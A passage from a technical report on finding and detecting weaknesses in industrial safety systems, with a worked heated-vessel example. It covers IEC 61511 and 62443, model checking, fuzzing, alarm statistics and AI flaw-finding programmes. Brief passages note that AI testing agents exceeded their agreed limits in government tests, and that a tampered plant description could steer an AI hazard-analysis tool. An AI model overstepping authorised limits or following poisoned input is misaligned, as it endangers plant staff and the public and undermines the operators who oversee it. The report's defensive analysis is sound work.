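None of these comparisons had a complete list of the system's real weaknesses to check against, so they can show that one method produced a longer or different list, but not what share of the weaknesses it found. A long list may also contain many trivial entries. The evidence supports using two methods with different starting points more strongly than it supports choosing one method as the best.

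### What the standards require

IEC 61511 has required a security review of safety systems since its 2016 edition. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, explain the two clauses involved. Clause 8.2.4 requires an assessment of the safety system and every device connected to it. The assessment must cover the threats, the weaknesses, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and what further protection the plant needs. Clause 11.2.12 requires a design that can withstand the risks identified in the assessment.

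IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. In the part on risk assessment, the owner defines the system, divides it into zones and the connections between them (conduits), and assesses the risk for each zone and conduit (IEC, 2020). The owner then sets a target security level for each and documents the requirements. On the heated vessel, the controller and the safety system would be separate zones, and the assessment would identify the shared workstation as a conduit between them. The owner can use ISA's review to set the target level, because a more severe consequence calls for a higher level.

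InstMC, a professional body for measurement and control engineers, says official guidance in Britain treats IEC 61511 as recognised good practice. But the clauses let the owner choose the method, so a plant could comply with a rather superficial review. Cusimano and Gale complain that IEC 61511 refers to 479 pages of guidance that don't explain concisely what to do.

Cusimano and Gale recommend a "cyber PHA", a workshop modelled on HAZOP that brings together people from operations, engineering, IT and health and safety, with an independent facilitator. Before the workshop, assessors visit the plant to compare the drawings with the real connections, taking care not to disturb anything. Cusimano and Gale consider questionnaires and interviews inadequate for a system that protects lives. They work for a company that sells these assessments, but their point is good because an analysis on paper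 would miss a modem that isn't in the drawings.

### The team and the attacker it imagines

The results of a hazard analysis depend heavily on who takes part. Torkildson and colleagues warn that another group could get different results from CHASSIS because it relies so much on expert judgement. They think STPA and FMVEA are easier to repeat, but that every method depends on its guide words and the team's knowledge. If nobody on the vessel's team knows that the maintenance database schedules the relief valve's test, the team will miss that weakness.

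Teams also have to imagine an attacker, and they may underestimate how capable the real one is. Sahay and colleagues found that none of the three methods they compared considers the attacker's skill or how easy a component is to attack, which leaves the person running the session to judge both. Cusimano and Gale acknowledge that no database of attack frequencies exists, so teams can only rank threats against one another. They still think a team can judge likelihood by looking at the threats and the weaknesses separately.

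IEC 62443 is more explicit about attackers' skill. Its four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against well-funded groups with specialist knowledge of control systems. Matching protection to the expected attacker is a sensible way to avoid overspending as long as specialist knowledge is scarce. AI weakens that assumption because a model can supply some of the knowledge an attacker lacks, as one did at Monterrey. A plant that chose a low level because only a specialist could attack it may need to reconsider.

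Any estimate of an attacker's skill can also go out of date quickly. A team that judged the danger by GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have badly underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra. Wright and colleagues point out that most hazard analysis happens early in design, and that there is little guidance on repeating it once the plant is running. A review from five years ago may still describe the vessel accurately but be wrong about what an attacker can now do.

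Starting from consequences largely avoids this problem. The team assumes an attacker can reprogram the safety system and asks only whether the vessel would then burst. The answer depends on the physics of the steel, steam and springs, so a better AI model does not change it. This is the best argument for Idaho National Laboratory's approach, and faster AI progress makes it stronger.

The approach still requires some estimate of attackers' skill, because few plants can afford every protection. When a team has to choose, Freeman and colleagues suggest considering how difficult each attack would be and whether anyone has used it before. These guesses about attackers affect only the order of the work. It seems safer to rank by severity first and use difficulty only to break ties.

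The severity threshold can also lead organisations to overlook attacks that hit many of them at once. A small town may decide that losing its pumps for a day isn't a catastrophe, and every other small town may decide the same. An attacker with AI could then stop the pumps in fifty towns on the same day. Freeman and colleagues do score how widely a technology is deployed, but each organisation scores only its own equipment. A state regulator could more easily see that fifty water systems use the same controller.

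Assuming a perfect attacker also doesn't help the team guard against harms it hasn't thought of, and an attacker's AI might find one of these in the plant's documents.

### Language models in the review

Hazard analysis is slow, depends on scarce experts and consists largely of text, so engineers have been trying language models on it since at least 2023. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites studies of models doing STPA and HAZOP, including one on whether a model can complete a HAZOP without human help.

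*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) tested ChatGPT on STPA. Without human intervention, ChatGPT could be too unreliable, but with a carefully designed process it could outperform human experts. STPA's third step, finding the unsafe control actions, depends most on the analyst's expertise, so help would be most valuable there, but errors would also be hardest to notice. ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2023, so the result is more useful for deciding how to organise the work than for estimating how often a current model is wrong.

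A single error rate would not distinguish invented hazards from overlooked ones. The team can reject an invented hazard in a few minutes, but an overlooked one may leave the plant running for years without a safeguard, and nobody reviewing the model's list will see anything wrong. A model that invents few hazards could therefore still be dangerous to rely on.

A plant can estimate how many hazards have been missed by having its engineers and a model draw up separate lists, which also keeps the engineers from simply agreeing with the model. Suppose the engineers list 40 genuine hazards, the model lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The model found 60 per cent of the engineers' hazards. If its 30 are also 60 per cent of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are still missing. The real number of missed hazards is probably higher, because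 the model was trained on the same kinds of textbooks and accident reports that the engineers studied and is likely to miss some of the same things.

The analysis tool can also be a weakness. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool, treating the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it found included reports sent out with unresolved errors, unlogged calls to the model, and results attributed to the wrong version of the model. The most worrying is a tampered description of the plant that steers the analysis. If someone altered the vessel's description to say that the safety system had its own workstation, the model could reason correctly and still report no shared weakness.

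Visiting the plant to check the description against it would catch this, and Cusimano and Gale already recommend such a visit for other reasons. A finished hazard study also needs protecting, because it lists ways to damage the plant and the safeguards that would fail together. An owner who uploads it to an outside AI service should know who else can read it.

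## Finding weaknesses by testing and proof

A hazard analysis of the heated vessel can show how much depends on the safety system closing the steam valve, but not whether the system's program actually closes it. To find that out, engineers have to examine the equipment itself, by reading its program, running it with unusual inputs, proving properties of it mathematically, or attacking it with the owner's permission.

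### Reading the program

The cheapest method is a review, in which someone who did not write the program compares it with the written requirements. A reviewer can notice things a test would probably miss, such as an instruction that no requirement calls for.

Reviewers have more trouble when the order of the instructions matters. In each cycle, called a scan, a controller reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom and updates its outputs. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a stairwell-light program supplied as an example with a commercial controller board. When someone presses the button, one instruction switches the light on. Because the light is now on, the next instruction switches it off in the same scan, so the button never works. The program is only two lines long in ladder diagram, a notation that resembles an electrical circuit, but the fault is not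 visible in the drawing.

A dead light switch is harmless, but engineers write many emergency stops and interlocks in the same notation.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is automated testing in which a program sends a controller huge numbers of random or malformed messages and records when the controller crashes, freezes or behaves oddly. Designers mostly test the messages they expect, so fuzzing can find mistakes that nobody thought to look for. On the heated vessel, a controller that crashes or freezes might leave the steam valve open.

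Fuzzing finds only the faults it happens to trigger. Suppose a controller fails only when one 32-bit number in a message has one particular value. At 100 messages a second, a tester would need 497 days to try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values. Fuzzers can do much better if they can track which parts of the program each message reaches, but manufacturers seldom let outsiders see inside a commercial controller. A clean result is therefore some evidence, but never proof, that a controller is robust, and the evidence gets stronger the longer the test runs.

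The tester also has to recognise a failure. A crash is obvious, but a controller that accepts a dangerous setting without any warning seems to be working normally. In their review of earlier research, Zhou and colleagues list a system that uses a language model to test real controllers but has no physical process attached. Such a test can find faults in a controller, but it can't measure their effect on a plant.

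### A small proof

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program obeys a stated rule in every possible run. For the vessel, the rule might be: *the heater is off whenever the pressure is above the limit.* The heater here is the steam, so "off" means that the controller has told the steam valve to close. Suppose the program has only two instructions:

1. If the pressure is above the limit, turn the heater off.
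2. If someone is pressing the start button, turn the heater on.

If neither applies, the heater stays as it was. An engineer would probably test this program by raising the pressure with the heater on and by pressing the button at normal pressure. The program would pass both tests, because the heater would turn off in the first and on in the second.

A model checker, the software that carries out such proofs, considers every case. It begins with the heater off, as it is when the controller starts up, and tries all four combinations of the two inputs. Some of them leave the heater on, so the checker tries the same four combinations from there. No other states appear, so these eight cases are all there are:

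| Heater before the scan | Pressure above the limit? | Start button pressed? | Heater after the scan | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | No | Off | Kept |
| Off | No | Yes | On | Kept |
| Off | Yes | No | Off | Kept |
| Off | Yes | Yes | On | **Broken** |
| On | No | No | On | Kept |
| On | No | Yes | On | Kept |
| On | Yes | No | Off | Kept |
| On | Yes | Yes | On | **Broken** |

The checker returns the fourth row as a counterexample, a run that breaks the rule. In that row, the pressure is too high and someone is pressing the button, so the second instruction undoes the first. This could happen if the button sticks, if an impatient operator holds it down, or if an intruder keeps sending the start command.

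The engineer can fix the program by swapping the two instructions so that the pressure check comes last. The rule then holds in all eight cases. Every scan begins with the heater either on or off, and the checker has covered both, so the rule holds after every scan for as long as the plant runs.

Real programs have too many cases to list. With 240 on/off inputs, a single scan has about 10^72 combinations, and testing a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered almost none of them. Checkers such as the one Dantas and colleagues built turn the program and the rule into logical equations and check whether any input could break the rule. To cover an endless series of scans, they use induction, showing that the rule holds at the start and that, if it has held so far, it also holds after the next scan. This works well for rules about the current scan, but the checker in *ESBMC-PLC*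 could not prove rules that depend on a longer history.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the written rule. If no rule limits temperature, the checker won't flag a program that keeps the heater on while the vessel overheats at moderate pressure. The agents in PLCBench reached harmful states through gaps like this. A program that never turns the heater on would also pass, even though the plant would produce nothing.

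A proof can also be empty. If a typing mistake sets the pressure limit higher than any possible reading, the program keeps the rule without doing anything, because the pressure never goes above the limit. Dantas and colleagues' tool checks that the dangerous condition can occur and flags the proof if it can't.

False sensor readings are a harder problem. The rule mentions pressure, but the program has only the sensor's reading. If an attacker holds the reading at its normal value while the real pressure climbs, the program leaves the heater on while still obeying its rule. The checker considered every possible reading, but confirmed only that the program responds correctly to each one. Engineers could add a second sensor and prove that the heater goes off if either reading is high, which would protect the vessel unless the attacker falsified both.

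The proof also applies only to the program that the checker examined, and only if the checker's assumptions hold. At Petro Rabigh, intruders altered the safety controllers' programs after installation, so a proof of the original program would no longer have applied. The assumptions can include timing. In one experiment by Dantas and colleagues, a proved limit of 50 milliseconds on the delay assumed that each scan took 10 milliseconds. A single 40-millisecond scan raised the actual delay to 80 milliseconds.

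### Verification in practice

The particle physics laboratory CERN reported in 2016 that formal checking had found 14 problems in its controller software. Its usual tests could not have found six of them. Four came from misunderstood requirements, and these may overlap with the six. In another presentation, CERN described checking about 30 safety functions in a program with 2,000 lines and 240 on/off inputs. Each check took a minute or two on average. CERN says it has found errors this way even in well-tested systems already in use, but that the method has a "(big) cost".

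Much of the work in formal verification is preparation. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the checking of a system that keeps people out of areas with particle beams at GSI, a German accelerator centre. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and a separate CERN team verified it. Some of the manufacturer's built-in functions were black boxes, so the verifiers had to simulate them, work out how they behaved and write equivalents, one of which took about 100 lines. The teams then corrected the program and the requirements until they matched.

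Across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement. The program did what the engineers wanted, but they had not written down the requirement in full. Typically, one requirement turns an output on, another turns it off, and neither specifies which takes precedence when both apply. The two-line vessel program has the same flaw. Much of the benefit of checking may therefore come from having to state the rules precisely, which a plant could do even without a checker.

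*ESBMC-PLC* has the largest set of published results among these studies. Of 241 test programs, the tool proved 127 safe, found rule violations in 90, and rejected 17 because they used features it could not handle. Its proofs for the other seven didn't count because they relied on a number growing too large for its storage and wrapping round to a wrong value.

None of the tool's verdicts was wrong, although the researchers had corrected one expected answer after an earlier run of the tool gave a different one. A second method supported the correction. The researchers had also written 217 of the 241 programs themselves. When they collected 413 programs by other people, mostly from teaching, laboratory and hobby projects, the tool could accept only 115. They acknowledge that the results don't yet show how well it would work on industrial code.

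Researchers are also using formal verification to detect sabotage. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) concerns malicious instructions that stay inactive until a particular condition occurs. Random tests may never produce that condition, but a checker that covers every input can identify it, provided that the hidden instructions break a rule someone has written.

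Few plants use any of these methods. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes a wide gap between research and ordinary controller engineering, which exists partly because most checkers were built for other programming languages.

### Real controllers and simulated processes

Hardware-in-the-loop tests like PLCBench, which connect real controllers to a simulated process, are also useful to defenders. Because the process is simulated, engineers can repeat failures such as a burst vessel as often as they need to, and find out whether a flaw in the controller leads to a dangerous condition or has no effect.

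The 240 attacks in PLCBench took 118 hours on real controllers. Zhou and colleagues reset the controller and process before every attack and verified the reset, which no operating plant would permit. But the processes were simplified models, so a flaw that depends on something the models leave out, such as a slow valve or foam in a tank, would not appear.

The same set-up can test whether a repair works. *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, describes the laboratory's AI agent, which is built on Claude and reconstructs known attacks from written descriptions. The agent runs the attack in an isolated, offline environment, defenders improve their protection, and the agent attacks again. Reconstructing an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant took three hours, and PNNL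 estimates that it would normally take weeks.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work done in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, so a current model would probably do better. Passing such a test shows that a plant can withstand attacks somebody has already described, which are the ones most attackers use.

### Why live plants are seldom tested

A penetration test can show how several minor weaknesses combine into a route through a plant. The owner and the testers agree in advance on what the testers may touch, when they may do it, and who can stop the test. If the testers get in, they have proved that a route exists, but the owner learns rather little if they fail. Even testers who get in may miss other routes. If a plant has ten routes in and the testers have an even, independent chance of finding each one, they would find all ten less than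 one time in a thousand.

Testers rarely attack the controllers of a running plant, because a mistake might stop a pump or close a valve. Some older controllers freeze when they receive a message they don't recognise, so even a test that isn't meant to change anything can disturb the process. Testing whether an intruder could disable the vessel's safety system would mean leaving the vessel without it for a while. A tester could also stop a plant by accident, as the intruders at Petro Rabigh did.

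Testers can instead attack the office network and the buffer zone, stopping before they reach the controllers. They can study recorded traffic from the rest of the plant, or attack a spare controller on a bench. A planned shutdown is the best opportunity to test the real equipment, because the steam is already off. None of these substitutes exactly matches the running plant. For example, a spare controller may have different settings, and a bench test won't reveal a forgotten modem in the plant.

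AI may make penetration tests cheaper. Alias Robotics says its agent solved 32 of 34 tasks in a 2025 industrial security contest, and NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes a US national laboratory's project to build an AI tool that tests OT environments by attacking them autonomously. But an AI agent may go beyond the limits set for a test, as some did in the AI Security Institute's tests, whereas human testers usually keep to the agreements they sign. A plant that uses an AI tester should therefore enforce the limits through its network, for example by physically disconnecting the safety system from anything the agent can reach.

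### Exercises

Exercises are a good way to find weaknesses in people and procedures. The largest is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre runs every year in Tallinn. According to the SANS Institute, a training company that helps to build it, more than 4,000 experts from 41 countries took part in April 2026. They defended simulated national infrastructure, including a power generation system with 69 physical industrial devices. If one team's generator failed, the power shortage spread to its neighbours.

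Tim Conway of SANS says the exercise is mainly about keeping infrastructure running through a successful attack. That can reveal problems no program check would find, such as a team that doesn't know what losing sight of a generator means. But almost all the participants are military specialists, and many had never worked with industrial controls. SANS reports that the teams improve every year but gives no measurements. An exercise on a simulated grid also doesn't reveal flaws in a particular power station. To find those, the station's own operators would have to practise its procedures.

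### Testing the plant's own AI

A plant that uses AI has another component to test, and the usual methods don't suit it well. A checker can prove that a two-line program follows a rule, but nobody can do the same for a large language model. The US government has built two test beds for AI in the energy sector.

The first is Mjölnir, which the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced in April. A utility or supplier uploads a model, and the test bed attacks it to measure how easily someone could manipulate its answers or extract private data. Because different models face the same attacks, a buyer can compare them. The vessel's owner could use a test like this to find out how much false data would make a maintenance model rate a failing valve as healthy.

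Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents, followed in July. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to use it. Testers can change a single part of the set-up, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the difference. They can also make a task harder until the model fails.

Changing the set-up matters because the same model can behave very differently with other tools or data, as the PLCBench agents did when they could see more of the process. A plant that connects a tested assistant to a new database therefore has reason to test it again. Neither announcement includes results, so it is too early to know how many flaws the test beds will find. A model that passes can still do harm if it has too much authority, because the tests don't measure the safeguards around it.

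### AI that looks for flaws

Defenders also use AI to search software for flaws before attackers find them. The largest public effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) launched in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

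Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It published figures for each stage between finding a serious flaw and fixing it:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reported it as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked the report | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
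| The software's maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

About nine in ten of the reports that people checked described a real flaw, which is very good for an automated search, but the model exaggerated the severity of many of the flaws. The figures can't show how many flaws it missed. Some of the 530 reports were unchecked because some maintainers had asked to receive them directly.

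Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had a known fix. Anthropic points out that most reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also says that some maintainers were overloaded and asked it to slow down. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), finds the low number of fixes suspicious and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold them, since describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Outside security firms did most of the checking, which makes the count of real flaws fairly credible. The figure for fixes is more than six months old, and the number has probably risen a good deal since.

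Industrial companies joined Project Glasswing late. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported their complaints in May. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including some in power and water, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Dragos, which has also joined, notes that developers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding on office systems. In September, OpenAI announced a $1 billion programme that includes subsidised access to its models for water systems and electricity providers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

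According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, NCSC advises organisations to think before they start such a search, since finding flaws can make them less secure if they have no process for ranking and fixing them. Most organisations would gain more from installing existing updates and controlling access. Those that do search should begin with systems that outsiders can reach, have people as well as AI check the results, and consider what the model can access and where their data goes. For the vessel's owner, that last point applies to both the controller's program and the hazard study.

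### Whether this favours defenders

Richard Horne, the head of NCSC, thinks AI of this kind could be a "net positive" for security if its developers keep it out of the wrong hands, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. The security company NCC Group gives two good reasons. Defenders can openly use the most capable models, while attackers have to hide their activity. And when a defender reports a flaw and the manufacturer fixes it, no attacker can use it anymore. The first advantage shrinks as the models that anyone can download improve, but the second doesn't depend on who has the better AI.

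An industrial flaw can remain in a plant long after the manufacturer has fixed it, because many plants can install updates only during a planned shutdown. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where to look. The NCSC says that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has shrunk to days, and that AI will almost certainly shorten it further.

Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a newly published flaw, and a vessel's owner installs updates once a year. The fix waits about six months on average, so the vessel is exposed for about 177 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises only to 181 days. For a vessel updated this rarely, the number of published flaws matters much more than the attackers' speed. Ten times as many discoveries would mean ten times as many known flaws that attackers could exploit during those six months.

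Most of those flaws may never be used in an attack. Digital Watch reports that more than 40,000 flaws received official numbers in 2025, while an American government list of flaws used in real attacks grew by about 400. An owner who can tell which flaws fall in that roughly 1 per cent has far less to repair. But the share is low partly because turning a flaw into an attack has taken so much skilled work. If AI makes that work easy, attackers will use more than 1 per cent of flaws.

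If defenders don't search for flaws, the plant is still unsafe, because attackers can run the same search and keep the results to themselves. Defenders gain most when they search before the equipment is in use. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a controller before selling it protects every future customer, and nobody has to stop a process to fix it. Defenders gain least with old controllers that outsiders can reach and whose makers no longer issue updates, because a search can then only help the attacker or warn the owner.

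A warning is still useful if the owner can respond without an update. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, the consultant Patrick Miller argues that owners who can't install a fix within three days should focus on their equipment's exposure to the internet, which they can control. Taking the vessel's controller off the internet would stop outside attackers from reaching it directly through any of its flaws, including undiscovered ones.

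## Noticing interference and closing the weakness

Tests before installation can show that the heated vessel's safeguards worked on the day of the test. Over the years the plant then runs, an intruder, a careless technician or the plant's own AI could alter a program, a setting or a reading. To notice this, staff can compare the controllers' programs with a trusted copy, look for commands that don't match any approved job, check whether the readings are physically possible, and trigger the safety system to see whether it still works.

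### Comparing programs with a trusted copy

A trusted copy, or "gold copy", is a controller's software as it was when engineers last tested and approved it. NSA, CISA and other agencies tell owners to verify their controllers' internal software against such a copy and to look for changes in the control program. If someone has deleted the instruction that closes the vessel's steam valve, an engineer can compare the two versions and see exactly where they differ, even if nobody predicted that attack.

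The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh automatically made a similar comparison between the programs in their duplicate processors, and the refinery stopped when the programs no longer matched. But the comparison would not have detected a malicious program that was running on both processors. The trusted copy therefore has to be somewhere an intruder in the control network cannot reach, such as on a disk in a locked cupboard.

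The result also depends on the computer that reads the program. Stuxnet infected the software that engineers used to inspect their controllers, and hid its code from the engineers. Reading the program with a clean laptop used for nothing else reduces this risk. The copy should also include settings, since raising the pressure limit can disable the safety function without changing any instructions. Staff have to update the copy after every approved change, or the comparison will flag the same harmless differences each week and a malicious one could go unnoticed among them.

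### How long a change stays hidden

A hidden fault goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average. The vessel's steam valve has 0.02 faults a year and is tested yearly, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Likewise, if someone changes the program at a random moment, the change stays hidden for an average of six months under yearly checks and 3.5 days under weekly ones.

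Suppose an intruder disables the safety system once a century. With yearly comparisons, the system is disabled without anyone noticing for an average of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, which raises its PFD from 0.01 to about 0.015. Weekly comparisons reduce the added 0.005 to about 0.0001, which is negligible.

These averages apply only if the pressure rises by chance while the system is disabled. An attacker who disables it and turns up the steam an hour later will usually have acted before the next weekly check. Weekly checks mainly protect against intruders who prepare and wait, as those at Petro Rabigh apparently meant to. An attacker who knows that engineers compare the programs every Monday morning can also act that afternoon and have almost a week before the next check, so it helps to vary the time.

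Proof tests are harder to repeat so often, because testing a safety function on a running plant usually means taking it out of service. If each test takes four hours, the valve's figures are:

| Test interval | PFD from hidden faults | Share of time out of service for tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.0002 | 0.0238 | 0.024 |
| One month | 0.0008 | 0.0055 | 0.0063 |
| Eleven weeks | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0043 |
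| One year | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |

Weekly testing would leave the vessel less protected than yearly testing. Testing during a planned shutdown avoids this problem because there is no steam to control, but shutdowns are rare. A plant can compare programs far more often, because this only requires reading from the controller and leaves the safety function working.

A proof test can also be incomplete. Suppose it finds only 90 per cent of the valve's faults, perhaps because technicians confirm that the valve receives the signal but not that it closes fully. The remaining faults stay until someone replaces the valve, say after 20 years:

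(0.9 × 0.02 × 1 / 2) + (0.1 × 0.02 × 20 / 2) = 0.009 + 0.02 = 0.029

That is nearly three times the PFD in the plant's risk calculation. A plant would therefore gain more from one complete test a year than from running the incomplete test more often.

Both checks are needed because comparing programs won't reveal a rusted valve, and a proof test can miss a malicious instruction that stays inactive until a particular date.

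### Commands that no approved job explains

Control networks are more predictable than office networks. The same few machines exchange the same kinds of messages all day, and people rarely reprogram a controller. The agencies suggest recording this normal pattern and alerting staff to departures from it. Departures include a command to change a controller outside maintenance hours, a new configuration with no matching work order, and a connection from a computer that engineers don't use for programming.

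On the heated vessel, a technician might have approval to adjust the temperature control between nine and eleven on Tuesday. The same adjustment at three on Sunday morning should prompt a phone call, even if it came from the technician's account.

An intruder who uses the technician's laptop on Tuesday at ten would pass this check. Urgent repairs would set off false alarms, because people fix the pump first and write the work order later. The check also needs a list of approved jobs that an intruder can't edit.

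Accounts that belong to programs rather than people are particularly hard to watch. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), attackers take over such accounts because their activity blends into normal business. The FBI recommends replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. An AI that adjusts the vessel's steam would have such an account and might send hundreds of legitimate commands a day. The plant could approve a fixed range of steam settings and treat any command outside it as suspicious, even if it comes from the genuine account.

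### Checking readings against physics

A falsified reading may contradict another one. If the vessel held only water and its steam, 120 °C would mean a pressure of about twice atmospheric, and 150 °C would mean almost five times. If a screen showed 150 °C and twice atmospheric pressure, at least one reading would be wrong. Similar checks work elsewhere. If ten cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank and six flow out, the level has to rise.

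Real instruments disagree slightly, so the check needs some tolerance, and a patient attacker can stay within it. An attacker could also replay yesterday's readings, which would all agree with one another because they were accurate when recorded.

The operator can expose a recording by changing the steam slightly at an unpredictable time, because only genuine readings will respond a little later. A simpler defence is a mechanical pressure gauge on the vessel, which staff read on their rounds and compare with the screen. An intruder can't alter the gauge through the network, but it helps only when somebody checks it.

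### Why most alarms are false

Software can make these checks continuously, but even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms, because real intrusions are so rare. Suppose a detector checks the vessel every minute and wrongly reports an intrusion in 0.01 per cent of checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so:

525,600 × 0.0001 = about 53 false alarms a year

Suppose also that one real intrusion happens every ten years and that the detector has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Over a decade, the plant gets about 526 false alarms and 0.95 real ones on average, so about one alarm in 550 is real.

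One false alarm a week is tolerable if each takes an hour to investigate, although staff may still get used to dismissing them.

| Change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 550 |
| The detector catches every intrusion | 1 in 530 |
| The detector raises a tenth as many false alarms | 1 in 56 |
| A second, independent check has to agree | 1 in 7 |

Catching every intrusion barely improves the odds that an alarm is real, so a buyer should ask about false alarms first. The last row assumes that the second check confirms 1 per cent of false alarms and 95 per cent of real ones. Because both checks must agree, together they catch only about 90 per cent of intrusions. The benefit of the second check disappears if both read the same sensor, because one faulty reading would then trigger both.

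The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common intrusions are. If AI made intrusions ten times as common, one alarm in 56 would be real, even with the same detector.

### Results from a test plant

Researchers often test detection methods on recordings from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small water treatment plant built for security research. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) used SWaT to test a system that predicts trouble and responds to it.

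An AI model forecasts the level in a tank. If the forecast goes above a safe limit, a language model proposes three ways to drain the tank. The system subtracts the drained water from the forecast, chooses the proposal that gives the lowest peak, and does nothing if none helps. In 15 trials with artificial disturbances, it kept the level below the limit five times, compared with four times using one older forecasting method and twice using another. The system rejected every physically invalid proposal.

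Ten of the 15 overflows still happened, and the difference between five and four could easily be chance. The score also came from the adjusted forecast, without moving any real water. More fundamentally, two of the three kinds of disturbance, used in ten of the trials, represented faulty or corrupted sensor readings. In a real plant, the water level might have been normal throughout those ten, and draining the tank would then have disrupted a healthy process.

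The recordings are also short. Gopali and colleagues used a set with three hours of normal operation and one hour of attacks. At one check a minute, the normal period gives 180 checks. A detector that raised no false alarms in those checks could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 1.7 per cent, which would mean more than 8,000 false alarms a year. Three hours of normal operation is therefore too short to show whether a plant should expect 53 false alarms a year or thousands.

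Published scores can also mislead because some researchers count a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. Suppose an attack lasts 20 minutes and the plant records a reading every second. A program that flagged 1 per cent of readings at random would almost certainly flag at least one of the 1,200 readings taken during the attack, and would be credited with detecting it.

A detector trained on SWaT has learned what is normal at only one small plant. A chemical works has different equipment, and what is normal there changes with the raw materials, the season and wear on parts. A plant that buys a detector should probably run it for several months and count its alarms without acting on them.

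### Automatic response

Attackers can act before defenders have time to meet. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide to defending against automated attacks, cites one security company's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get beyond the first system they reached. Dragos concludes from the Monterrey attack that AI leaves defenders less time between a break-in to the office network and an attempt to attack the plant.

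The FBI therefore wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected systems, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. That is good advice for an office, where isolating a healthy computer by mistake costs somebody an hour's work. In a plant, the cost of a mistake depends on what the system disconnects:

| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false |
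|---|---|
| Cut the link between the office and the plant | The office loses live production figures |
| Suspend a supplier's account | Remote maintenance waits |
| Block changes to controllers' programs | An urgent repair waits |
| Disconnect the controller from the operator's screen | The operator can't see or adjust the vessel |
| Shut off the steam | Production stops and staff have to restart the process |

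The first three are good candidates for automation. If each of the 53 false alarms a year cut the office link for an hour, the link would be down 0.6 per cent of the time. But shutting off the steam 53 times a year would be intolerable, and managers would soon disable the detector. An attacker who learned what triggers the detector could also use it to stop the plant. Stopping a waterworks or a hospital can itself endanger people, so a shutdown might be the attacker's whole aim.

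The vessel's safety system automatically shuts off the steam when the pressure is too high, whether or not anyone has noticed an intruder. As long as the intruder can't reach that system, the vessel doesn't need a detector that works faster than an AI. Detection speed matters much more in plants where the safety logic runs in a controller that the intruder can reprogram.

The FBI advises organisations to decide before any warning arrives which protections act on their own, who may act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. It also suggests testing two protections on one essential service and then repeating an everyday task to check that the service still works. At the vessel's plant, staff could cut the office link during a quiet shift and confirm that the operator can still see and change the temperature. Without that test, they might not learn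 until an attack that the alarm software depends on a server in the office.

Automatically blocking internet addresses needs similar care. The FBI warns that cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used last month may now belong to a harmless user, such as the firm that maintains the plant's compressor.

### From a flaw to its repair

Investigating an alarm sometimes reveals a flaw in the controller itself, which the plant can't repair alone. Whoever finds such a flaw normally reports it privately and gives the manufacturer time, often 90 days, to write a fix before publishing anything.

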